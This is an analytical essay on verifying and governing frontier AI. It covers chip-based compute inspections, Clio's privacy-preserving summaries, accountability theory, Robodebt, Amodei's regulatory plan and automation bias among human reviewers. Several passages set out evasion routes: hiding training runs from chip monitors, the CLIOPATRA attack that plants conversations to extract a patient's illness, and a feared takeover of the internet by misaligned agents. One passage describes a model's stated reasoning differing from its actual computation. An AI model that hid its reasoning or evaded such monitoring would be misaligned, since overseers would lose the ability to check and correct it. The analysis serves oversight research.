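Suppose a law caps any training run at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. (The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than this carries systemic risk, but doesn't forbid it.) A company with 100,000 chips says its largest run used 10,000 of them for 20 days, or 1,728,000 seconds. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total was:

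10,000 × 1,728,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.9 × 10²⁴

That is under the cap. An inspector has to check that the company described this run truthfully and that it didn't hide a larger one. These figures are invented, but the procedure follows Shavit's design:

1. Governments track chip sales, so that the company can't build up a secret stock.
2. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. Weights change throughout training, so the snapshots are a fingerprint of the run.
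3. The company keeps a transcript of each run, including its data, settings and intermediate weights. It gives the inspector only a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the transcript.
4. The inspector picks chips at random and collects the hashes of their snapshots.
5. The company says which transcript accounts for each snapshot. The two sides then check together, without exposing the contents, that training from that transcript would have produced those weights.
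6. If every snapshot belongs to a run below the cap, the company passes.

The hash is a cryptographic commitment. Changing one comma in the transcript would produce a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another transcript with the same one. The company therefore can't rewrite its account after learning which chips the inspector picked. To stop the inspector from guessing a likely transcript and testing the guess, the company can add a secret random number before calculating the hash:

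commitment = hash(random number, transcript)

Random sampling makes it hard to hide a large run. If a secret run used a share f of the company's chips and the inspector examines n of them, the chance of picking at least one that took part is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the run used 1,000 of the 100,000 chips, f is 0.01, and examining 300 chips gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that was used. The company could use fewer chips, but the run would then take longer than the roughly 290 days that 1,000 chips need to reach the cap, which leaves plenty of time for snapshots to accumulate. The calculation assumes that every chip involved kept a usable snapshot and that the company couldn't tamper with the firmware.

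Secure hardware is meant to justify that assumption. A chip can use a secret key to sign a statement of which firmware it is running. Some processors also contain an enclave, a sealed area that runs an agreed program on data that even the machine's owner can't read. The company could load its transcript into an enclave, which would compare it with the snapshots and release only the result. But the manufacturer installs the keys, so both sides have to trust the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector might reasonably doubt an American chip's statement about an American company, and vice versa.

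A zero-knowledge proof would reduce the need for that trust. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, one red and one green. He holds them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If she can see the colours, she will always be right. A bluffer would have to guess, with a half chance of being right each time and about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

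A company could in principle prove in this way that its training run followed the rules, but producing the proof takes far more computation than the run. In 2023 Shavit judged that cryptographic methods were too inefficient for the largest models. If a proof took 1,000 times as long as the training, proving a 20-day run on the same machines would take about 55 years. Shavit's design avoids most of this extra computation, but it needs secure chips and leaves technical problems unsolved.

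### What monitoring chips would miss

Shavit compares the system to the inspection of nuclear facilities, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. The comparison is weaker after training. Uranium is difficult to make and move, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them without a trace and run them on ordinary hardware. By 2023, companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Because of those chips, an inspector could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size.

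The design depends on dangerous models continuing to need enormous training runs. If better methods let a developer reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, a fixed cap would allow models that it once ruled out. Lowering the cap would extend monitoring to more companies and eventually to personal computers. Shavit deliberately excludes personal computers because monitoring what citizens do on their own machines would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

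Buyers may also refuse chips that report on them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the argument that a US tracking requirement could drive foreign customers to other suppliers, leaving the United States with less to monitor. Buyers would probably also care how much a chip reports. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the Chip Security Act postponed more invasive measures, such as having chips send data about their operation or slowing them down remotely, until after a feasibility study. Buyers who accept a location check now could still wonder what later firmware updates will add.

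### How Clio summarises conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic already uses to answer questions about private conversations without showing the conversations to the person asking. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and writes a short answer to a question such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Claude then gives each remaining group a title and a summary, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. Finally, the system arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

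To measure Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84 per cent. People who compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries judged 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so expense is not the obstacle that it is with zero-knowledge proofs.

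These results show that Clio sorts conversations well by topic, but it is less reliable when a question calls for judgement. Anthropic warns researchers that if they ask what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will always find something. Researchers using the system cannot read the original conversations, so such mistakes are hard to notice.

The privacy protections also limit what Clio can do for safety. A rule that hides small groups would hide a lone user planning an attack, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It did uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam, because they formed a large group. For safety investigations, however, Anthropic runs a version without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace its results to individual accounts.

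In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the research version of the system, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote their own questions. Each group received summaries of about 250,000 conversations but never the conversations themselves. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated work to Claude that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

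### Leaks through small groups

A summary can reveal something about one person even if it names nobody. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives an example in which 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium. The system hides the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a breach only if it exposes an identifiable person, group or organisation.

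Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify people from the published summaries and failed. At most, they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This is good evidence that those summaries don't reveal who people are, but the specialists worked only from what Anthropic had published and didn't try to plant conversations of their own.

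In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested that kind of attack on their own copy of Clio. They added invented medical conversations, as targets, to 1,000 real conversations from a public collection. They then planted others designed to land in the same group as a target and make the system reveal the patient's illness. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models running the system, the attack extracted the illness from 17 per cent of the targets and was right every time. With the most vulnerable family of models, the figure was 65 per cent. When the collection grew to 100,000 conversations, the attack on Claude models succeeded for only 2 per cent of targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms.

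Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical, because planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Sampling protects any one person well. If a study used one conversation in 1,000 (an invented figure), an attacker who needed about 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 50,000. Even then, the sample would omit the target's own conversation 999 times out of 1,000. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that other malicious users have reportedly submitted huge numbers of conversations. Even if only a few among millions of users were exposed, the exposure would be serious for them.

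The underlying disagreement is about what counts as proof of privacy. Clio relies on several protections that have worked in tests. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to results. For any possible result, it requires that:

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data)

With ε set to 0.1, your data can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, whatever else the attacker knows. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are difficult to apply to written summaries, though Annamalai and colleagues mention a rival system that provides them. The noise also obscures small groups that an overseer may have good reason to study. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes, which will involve the same trade-off between privacy and oversight.

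### Tools for slowing AI research

On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatories by the next day, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Willison (2026) later reported 1,324, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one immediately.

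Verification matters to this request because a company that slows down alone may lose to a competitor that only pretends to slow down. Shavit designed the chip inspections for such a competitor, which would break a rule only if it could still appear to obey. The inspections would suit an agreement to delay very large training runs.

They would be less useful for slowing automated research, in which AI agents write code and run many smaller experiments that could each stay below a cap on single runs. An agreement could instead limit the total computing power that a company uses for AI research, but inspectors would then have to identify which computing was for research. Snapshots could help them distinguish training, which changes a model's weights, from running a finished model. But snapshots couldn't show whether the finished model was answering customers or doing AI research.

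A system like Clio might estimate how much of the agents' work was AI research without revealing the work itself. METR is using its part of the trial to study how much time coding agents save, and hopes to learn how much they speed up research. But METR received summaries of consumers' conversations, while an agreement on pacing would require information about what happens inside AI companies. The companies would also have a reason to cheat. In the trial, Anthropic chose the sample and ran the software. Cooperating researchers can accept that, but a competitor or a foreign government would need some proof that the company had included all its agents and reported the true result.

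### Who may ask which question

Even with better cryptography, someone would still have to decide what an overseer should be allowed to know. Shavit's system could check whether training data contained code for cyberattacks, but a government could also use it, like Bostrom's system, to target political writing. Trask and colleagues accept this, describing their tools as morally neutral and saying that anyone who designs an "ideal" flow of information must ask whom it is ideal for. They start from Nissenbaum's contextual integrity but leave others to decide which flows are appropriate.

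An answer can also harm people it doesn't identify. Lyon's objection to treating privacy as an individual matter applies here, because an accurate statistic about a minority's conversations could help the police decide which neighbourhood to watch. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, which removes one version of this danger. But under Anthropic's rules for published data, facts about large groups don't count as breaches of privacy, and concerns about groups are left to whoever designs and approves each study.

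People who fear catastrophe can reply that governments will act with or without these tools. A government that can't tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one may restrict both, and one that doesn't trust a company's figures may demand to see everything. Asking the company a narrow question and verifying the answer is better than either. This is a good argument for developing the tools, but only if the question stays narrow, and earlier monitoring systems have often been put to new uses.

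Flow governance can make new uses harder by splitting a key among several parties, so that the system answers no new question unless all of them agree. Trask and colleagues suggest giving a share of control to groups that represent consumers, though somebody still has to choose those groups and decide what happens if they refuse. Anthropic's trial had no such arrangement, and the people whose conversations Claude had read had no vote on which questions were asked. The company picked three research groups it already knew, its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the groups' questions, and its own researchers made the final decision about what to release.

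## Accountability: who must answer to whom

A company that decides for itself what outsiders can see, as Anthropic did in that trial, may behave well, but it doesn't have to answer to anyone. Scholars of public administration have described in some detail what accountability requires, and many AI safety promises leave out part of it.

### A duty to explain and a risk of consequences

The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complains that the word "accountability" has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He uses it more narrowly, for a relation in which an actor, such as a minister or a company, must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

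Consequences can be formal, like a fine or a veto, or informal, like bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman, who investigates complaints against public bodies, often can't give those bodies orders but can persuade parliament to act.

Under this definition, publishing a report does not by itself make a company accountable. Suppose a company reports, over 200 pages, that its new model passed the company's tests of whether it would help with biological weapons. A biologist who reads the report and suspects that the testers gave up too soon can write to the company, but it needn't reply. Even if she decides that the tests were worthless, the company can still release the model. Bovens regards openness as a prerequisite for accountability because it can give a forum the information it needs, but no particular forum has to scrutinise what an organisation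 publishes.

American law has so far mostly required disclosure. California and New York make developers of frontier models publish a safety framework and an assessment of each model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* later distinguished accountability as a virtue, which people praise in an organisation, from accountability as a mechanism, through which a forum can call the organisation to account. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions. This is a claim to the virtue, and a company can make it sincerely even if no such mechanism exists.

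A frontier AI company faces several forums with different concerns, but none of them routinely asks whether the next training run should go ahead. Investors can replace the directors, but they mostly ask about revenue. A court can order a company to hand over documents and pay damages, but only in the dispute before it, such as British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Legislators can summon a chief executive and change the law, but they know little about a model beyond what the company tells them.

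A forum also has to work out whom to blame, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a forum could hold OpenAI as a whole responsible, or its chief executive, or any member of staff, or it could judge each person by what they did. Judging each person separately is the fairest approach but needs the most evidence. AI agents make assigning blame harder, because an agent may take the decisive step and can't pay a fine. The forum then has to judge the people who gave the agent its task and its access.

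### Decisions without reasons

Clarke thinks that many AI systems leave a forum with nothing to judge. When a bank refuses someone a loan, that person may want to know why. If programmers wrote the bank's software as an explicit procedure, an employee can follow the steps and find, for example, that the applicant's disposable income fell below a threshold. If the bank used a neural network, Clarke says, the only available explanation is that the network's weights were in a state that led to a refusal. If the network keeps learning, the bank may be unable to recreate that state.

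Clarke wants someone to be able to investigate the decisions that people dispute, though most decisions are never disputed and so never need a reason. Clarke (2019), in *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence*, argues that irresponsible behaviour is inevitable once organisations know that nobody can show they are to blame. A tribunal that can't discover the reason for a decision can't say whether it was a good one. Clarke (2026), in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, says the tribunal can then either excuse the organisation or apply strict liability and find for the complainant, whether or not the organisation was at fault.

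This argument doesn't distinguish enough between the reason for one output and the reasons for using the system at all. A bank that can't explain a refusal can still explain why it bought the software, how it tested it and how often it makes mistakes, and a court can judge those answers. An auditor who doesn't know how the software works can show that it rejects women more often than men with the same finances. But these checks concern many cases together, and an applicant the software wrongly rejected needs someone to examine her case.

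### How Robodebt came apart

Clarke contrasts opaque models with Robodebt, whose mistake people could find because programmers had written its logic as an explicit procedure. Australian welfare payments depended on each fortnight's earnings, while the tax office held yearly figures. In many cases the software divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

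Suppose, with invented figures, that a cleaner earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. She has no work in the other 13 fortnights and claims a benefit of $500 in each. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100. She earned nothing while claiming, so she owes nothing. The software calculates:

average income = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

benefit due = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight

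alleged debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

Anyone who can follow this arithmetic can see the mistake, but correcting it took years. The scheme began in 2015 and soon grew. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that reviews welfare decisions, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department kept sending demands to other people and didn't appeal his rulings, so no court considered the question. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It announced refunds in 2020. A royal commission, which is a public inquiry that can compel witnesses, reported in 2023. The Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

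The tribunal could question the department and judge it, but each ruling affected only one person's debt. People found the error because the logic was readable, but that gave no one the power to stop the scheme.

Clarke is right that the explicit procedure helped, but it may have mattered less than he suggests. The legal objection was that an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A court that required the department to prove the debt could raise the same objection to a neural network's estimate. But Robodebt often left people to disprove the debt by finding payslips several years old. An opaque system would be most dangerous under that arrangement, because people would have to disprove a figure without knowing how it was calculated.

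### What interpretability research can explain

Clarke says that efforts to build AI that explains itself have produced little of value. That is too dismissive of interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a Claude model reached its answers. When they asked the model how it had added two numbers, it described the school method of carrying the one. Internally, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

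The researchers found something close to the real reason for an output, and it differed from the model's stated explanation. But they wrote that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A tribunal would need an account of the disputed decision that is complete enough to rule out a hidden factor, such as the applicant's race, and that an independent expert could check. Interpretability researchers can't yet routinely provide one. Asking a model to write out its reasoning is easier, but the addition example shows why a tribunal shouldn't rely on that explanation.

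### Two warnings from privacy law

A duty to explain can also turn into paperwork. The American law professor Ari Ezra Waldman studied privacy professionals, lawyers and the firms that sell them compliance software. His *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) reports that symbols of compliance were replacing real protection. Legislators write a vague duty, such as designing products with privacy in mind. Companies leave their compliance staff to decide what it means, and the staff produce policies, training courses and assessments. Regulators and judges then begin to accept these as proof that the company has obeyed the law, even if the product collects as much data as before.

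Waldman's research explains how this happens but gives weaker evidence of how often. Some paperwork is also useful, since an engineer who has to write down a risk may decide to remove it. But the mechanism applies readily to AI safety, where a duty to keep risk "acceptable" is at least as vague as a duty to respect privacy.

Margot Kaminski, another American law professor, questions the choice of risk regulation itself in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023). Under this approach, companies identify possible harms in advance and reduce them. Kaminski argues that it tends to favor fixing a technology and seldom leads anyone to consider whether people should use it at all. It handles hard-to-measure harms poorly, and it can disguise a political choice as a technical one. It also isn't usually designed to compensate the people who get hurt. Lawsuits could compensate them, and a company that keeps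 losing in court would also learn which of its products are dangerous.

Robodebt illustrates both complaints. A better formula would have reduced the errors, but someone also needed to ask whether the government should use a computer to accuse people of owing money on such evidence, and those who had already paid needed refunds.

### Clarke's marks for the EU AI Act

Information systems scholars have also written about regulation. The four editors who called for research into AI hype also wrote *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (2025) for the Journal of Information Technology. Clarke went further and scored the EU's AI Act out of 100, allowing up to 5 points for each of six criteria on process and up to 7 for each of ten criteria on the product and its outcomes.

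Clarke gave the rules on prohibited uses a bare pass on process and a fail on the rest. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets benefits, received a "Very Bad Fail". Clarke thought the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to frontier companies, were too slight to be worth marking.

Clarke's objections are more useful than his marks, which he admits are subjective. The EU AI Act's eight prohibitions have more than 20 exclusions. Companies can often decide for themselves whether their system counts as high-risk. Article 86 is headed "Right to explanation", but it entitles a person to learn only what role the AI played and the "main elements" of the decision. Clarke points out that neither is the reason for the decision.

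Smuha (2025) similarly finds that many of the Act's main provisions delegate regulatory tasks to AI providers. Clarke quotes the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who objects that companies help write the technical standards and then assess their own compliance. Waldman would expect paperwork to replace protection under these conditions.

Clarke's verdict is harsh in places. He saw no sign of enforcement by the EU's AI Office in early 2026, but the office could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until that August. Privacy law may also fill part of the gap he finds in Article 86. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about an automated credit check, that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. However, the EU has postponed many of the high-risk rules to late 2027 and 2028, so people will wait longer for the protections that matter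 most to them.

Clarke prefers co-regulation, in which everyone affected helps to draft detailed codes and a statute makes the codes enforceable. He says the Act resembles co-regulation but gives companies far too much influence over the drafting.

### Amodei's plan

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency and that governments should test frontier models much as aviation regulators test aircraft. That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so (Amodei, 2026). He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

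Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed in November with five principles for a law. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or put one to use internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would test each model, and the government could block its release, its training or its internal use.
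- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A "speed limit", perhaps a waiting period, would restrict the use of a much stronger model to improve later ones.
- The law would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting the model do research on future ones. But Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that refused to cooperate could endanger everyone.

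The plan is much closer to Bovens's definition than a duty to publish is. Companies would have to explain themselves to a forum that could question and stop them. The power to block training also addresses one of Kaminski's complaints, because the government could decide that nobody should build a particular model.

The plan does much less about her other complaint. The mandatory tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a chatbot company wrongly reported someone to the police, or a model wrongly rejected a job applicant, nothing in the five principles would help them. Stanton quotes the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy, who sees some hope for a national privacy law once Democrats take control of Congress in January. Another interviewee expects President Trump to veto any regulation of AI.

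### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to control. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. Large companies can afford testers and lawyers more easily than new competitors can, and a limit on the pace of progress could protect whichever company is ahead.

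In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

The charge is a good reason to read the plan closely, but it doesn't show the plan is bad. A rule can suit a company and still protect the public, and this one would let the government block Anthropic's own models. Capture is more likely to come through the parts nobody has written yet, such as what counts as an "unacceptable" risk and who qualifies as a tester.

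OpenAI's proposals have a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the proposals describe preemption, under which federal law would override state law, in far more detail than they describe the bodies that would assess the models. A company could therefore escape state regulation before anything was ready to replace it.

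### Who watches the evaluators

Anthropic's experiment with evaluators shows how much such details matter. By October 2026, six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its findings, though Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive ones. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces a similar arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture and acknowledges that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

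SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with banks is weakest on this last point, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors if it dislikes their report. METR itself has disclosed that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

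METR has nevertheless published unwelcome facts, including how much of its best evidence Anthropic had redacted. That candour counts in METR's favour, but the redactions also show that Anthropic controlled the evidence.

Another difficulty is that an evaluator may have a financial interest in the result. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose work elsewhere if it found that frontier models are unsafe.

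Anthropic's June proposals included a partial remedy. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to companies so that no company could choose a lenient one, though someone would then have to check the ratings.

Bovens's account suggests how to deal with this regress. In a parliamentary system, officials answer to a minister, the minister to parliament and members of parliament to voters, so most of the people in the chain both judge and face judgement. The forums that might judge a frontier company can be compared in the same way:

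| Forum | What it can see | What it can impose | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers of a safety report | Whatever the company publishes | Bad publicity | Nobody in particular |
| METR, inside Anthropic | Internal tools and discussions with staff | A critical report, with some redactions | Its own board |
| A licensed tester, under Amodei's plan | The model it tests | Findings that could lead the government to block the model | The agency that licenses it |
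| The EU's AI Office | Documents and models it asks for | Fines | The European Commission and the EU's courts |
| A court | Evidence relevant to the case | Damages and orders | Higher courts |

METR is in the weakest position of the organised forums because its access depends on the company it judges. A licensed tester would be in a stronger position if the licensing agency could revoke its licence for careless work and the company couldn't choose a replacement. The agency would also need oversight, particularly when another part of the same government wants to use the models, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Amodei asks for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions to block a model. The same process should apply to decisions to approve one, since a regulator under political pressure could wrongly approve a model as well as wrongly block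 it.

### When redress comes too late

People who fear catastrophe can reply that accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, when an actor explains what it has already done. That works for Robodebt, where the government could return the money, but nobody can compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and after an extinction there would be no forum left to answer to. Amodei gives this kind of reason for slowing down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, and he wants the means to prevent this to be ready before then.

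The threat of a lawsuit deters companies less as the possible harm grows. If an accident has probability p and would do damage H, the expected damage is pH. A company with assets A can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is:

p × min(H, A)

A company worth $1 trillion could pay for only a tenth of the damage from an accident that cost $10 trillion. Clarke's strict liability doesn't solve this, because it makes the company easier to sue but doesn't increase the amount it can pay. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers could pay.

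This is a convincing argument for testing and vetoes before a company trains or releases the most dangerous models, but it gives little reason to neglect redress, which serves a different purpose. Most harms from AI are small enough to repair, and the people who suffer them are often the first to know that a system has gone wrong. A regulator that ignored their complaints would lose some of its best evidence about which systems to stop.

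Prevention also depends on honest investigation of accidents short of catastrophe. OpenAI chose which days the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in would examine. A regulator that could block models but not widen that inquiry would have to judge the next model on the evidence OpenAI chose to provide.

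## Human oversight in public administration and in AI safety research

Laws on automated decisions often rely on one person, such as an official, banker or doctor, to check a machine's recommendation before acting on it. Unlike evaluators and licensing agencies, which judge how a company behaves in general, this person sees individual cases and can prevent a wrongful refusal or accusation. Legal scholars, public administration scholars and AI safety researchers have all studied how well people do this work.

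### What a reviewer needs

Suppose software recommends that a welfare office refuse a claim for disability benefit, and the refusal needs an official's approval. If the recommendation is wrong, the official first has to notice the error, then know the right answer or how to find it. He also needs the time to look into the case, the authority to overrule the software, and the willingness to do so even if his manager expects him to close 40 cases a day.

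Suppose he has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of these five conditions once he has met the ones before it (an invented figure). His chance of correcting the mistake is then:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

An official who seems fairly reliable at every step would let two thirds of the mistakes through. Giving him complete authority and changing nothing else would raise his chance of stopping a mistake to only 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

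Correcting mistakes is also only one of the jobs that laws give to people. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several others. A person may be there to:

- take over or shut the system down in an emergency;
- give reasons for a decision, so that others accept it as legitimate;
- protect the dignity of whoever the decision affects;
- bear the responsibility if something goes wrong;
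- slow the process down.

These jobs call for different conditions. Someone meant to slow decisions down succeeds by taking time, which would make them a poor emergency backup. A person who is there to take the blame doesn't need to be able to change anything.

Lawmakers often notice a weakness in a machine and simply add a person to make up for it. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can have the weaknesses of both, although lawmakers expect it to have their strengths. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide what the person's job is and then regulate the person and the machine as one system, much as engineers design a control room around what its operators can do.

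### Green's 41 policies

Few existing rules do this, judging by *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about tools that predict risk in American criminal courts and one county's child welfare service.

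Twenty of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. An agency can get around such a rule by having someone approve every recommendation without reading it. Another fourteen stress that the person has discretion to disagree with the machine. The other seven require "meaningful" involvement, which generally means that the reviewer can overrule the machine, understands how it works and weighs other information.

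Green compared these demands with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably meet any of them. Police officers in London believed that matches from a live facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they frequently do so to detain someone whose score favored release, and they are often harsher when the defendant is Black. Explanations of how an algorithm works, which several of the policies recommend, can lead people to trust it more even when it is wrong.

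Green also argues that requiring human oversight can do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, it raises the same concerns that discretion was supposed to address.

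Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man after a plainly incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators deserved some of the blame, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that staff can oversee it. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

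Green's count describes the documents he found, which aren't a random sample of the world's laws. The research on reviewers is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He mentions a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Decision-makers Processing of AI Algorithmic Advice* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021) compared advice from algorithms with advice from human experts and found no automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. One of its experiments involved 1,345 civil servants, though it took place soon after a Dutch scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. These findings don't undermine Green's proposal, because it would require evidence about each system and doesn't depend on reviewers always failing.

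### Two experiments on automation bias

Medical experiments have measured large effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

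| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice. A real product might make fewer mistakes or more obvious ones. The experiment also doesn't show whether a colleague's wrong advice would have misled the radiologists as badly.

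The radiologists failed to notice errors or doubted their own judgement. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a European Commission experiment in which some reviewers were told what was wrong with the system. They recruited 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some received no advice, some were advised by a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some by a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned those advised by the generic AI that following its advice might lead them to discriminate.

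The professionals were equally likely to follow either system. The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because people overrode it in favour of their compatriots. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, and the generic AI was slightly more accurate on the data used to build it, so they may have had a financial reason to accept its advice. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own idea of fairness. Only 13 people were interviewed, but their answers suggest that some reviewers see the problem and still don't act.

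The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's errors less often when doing so took extra work.

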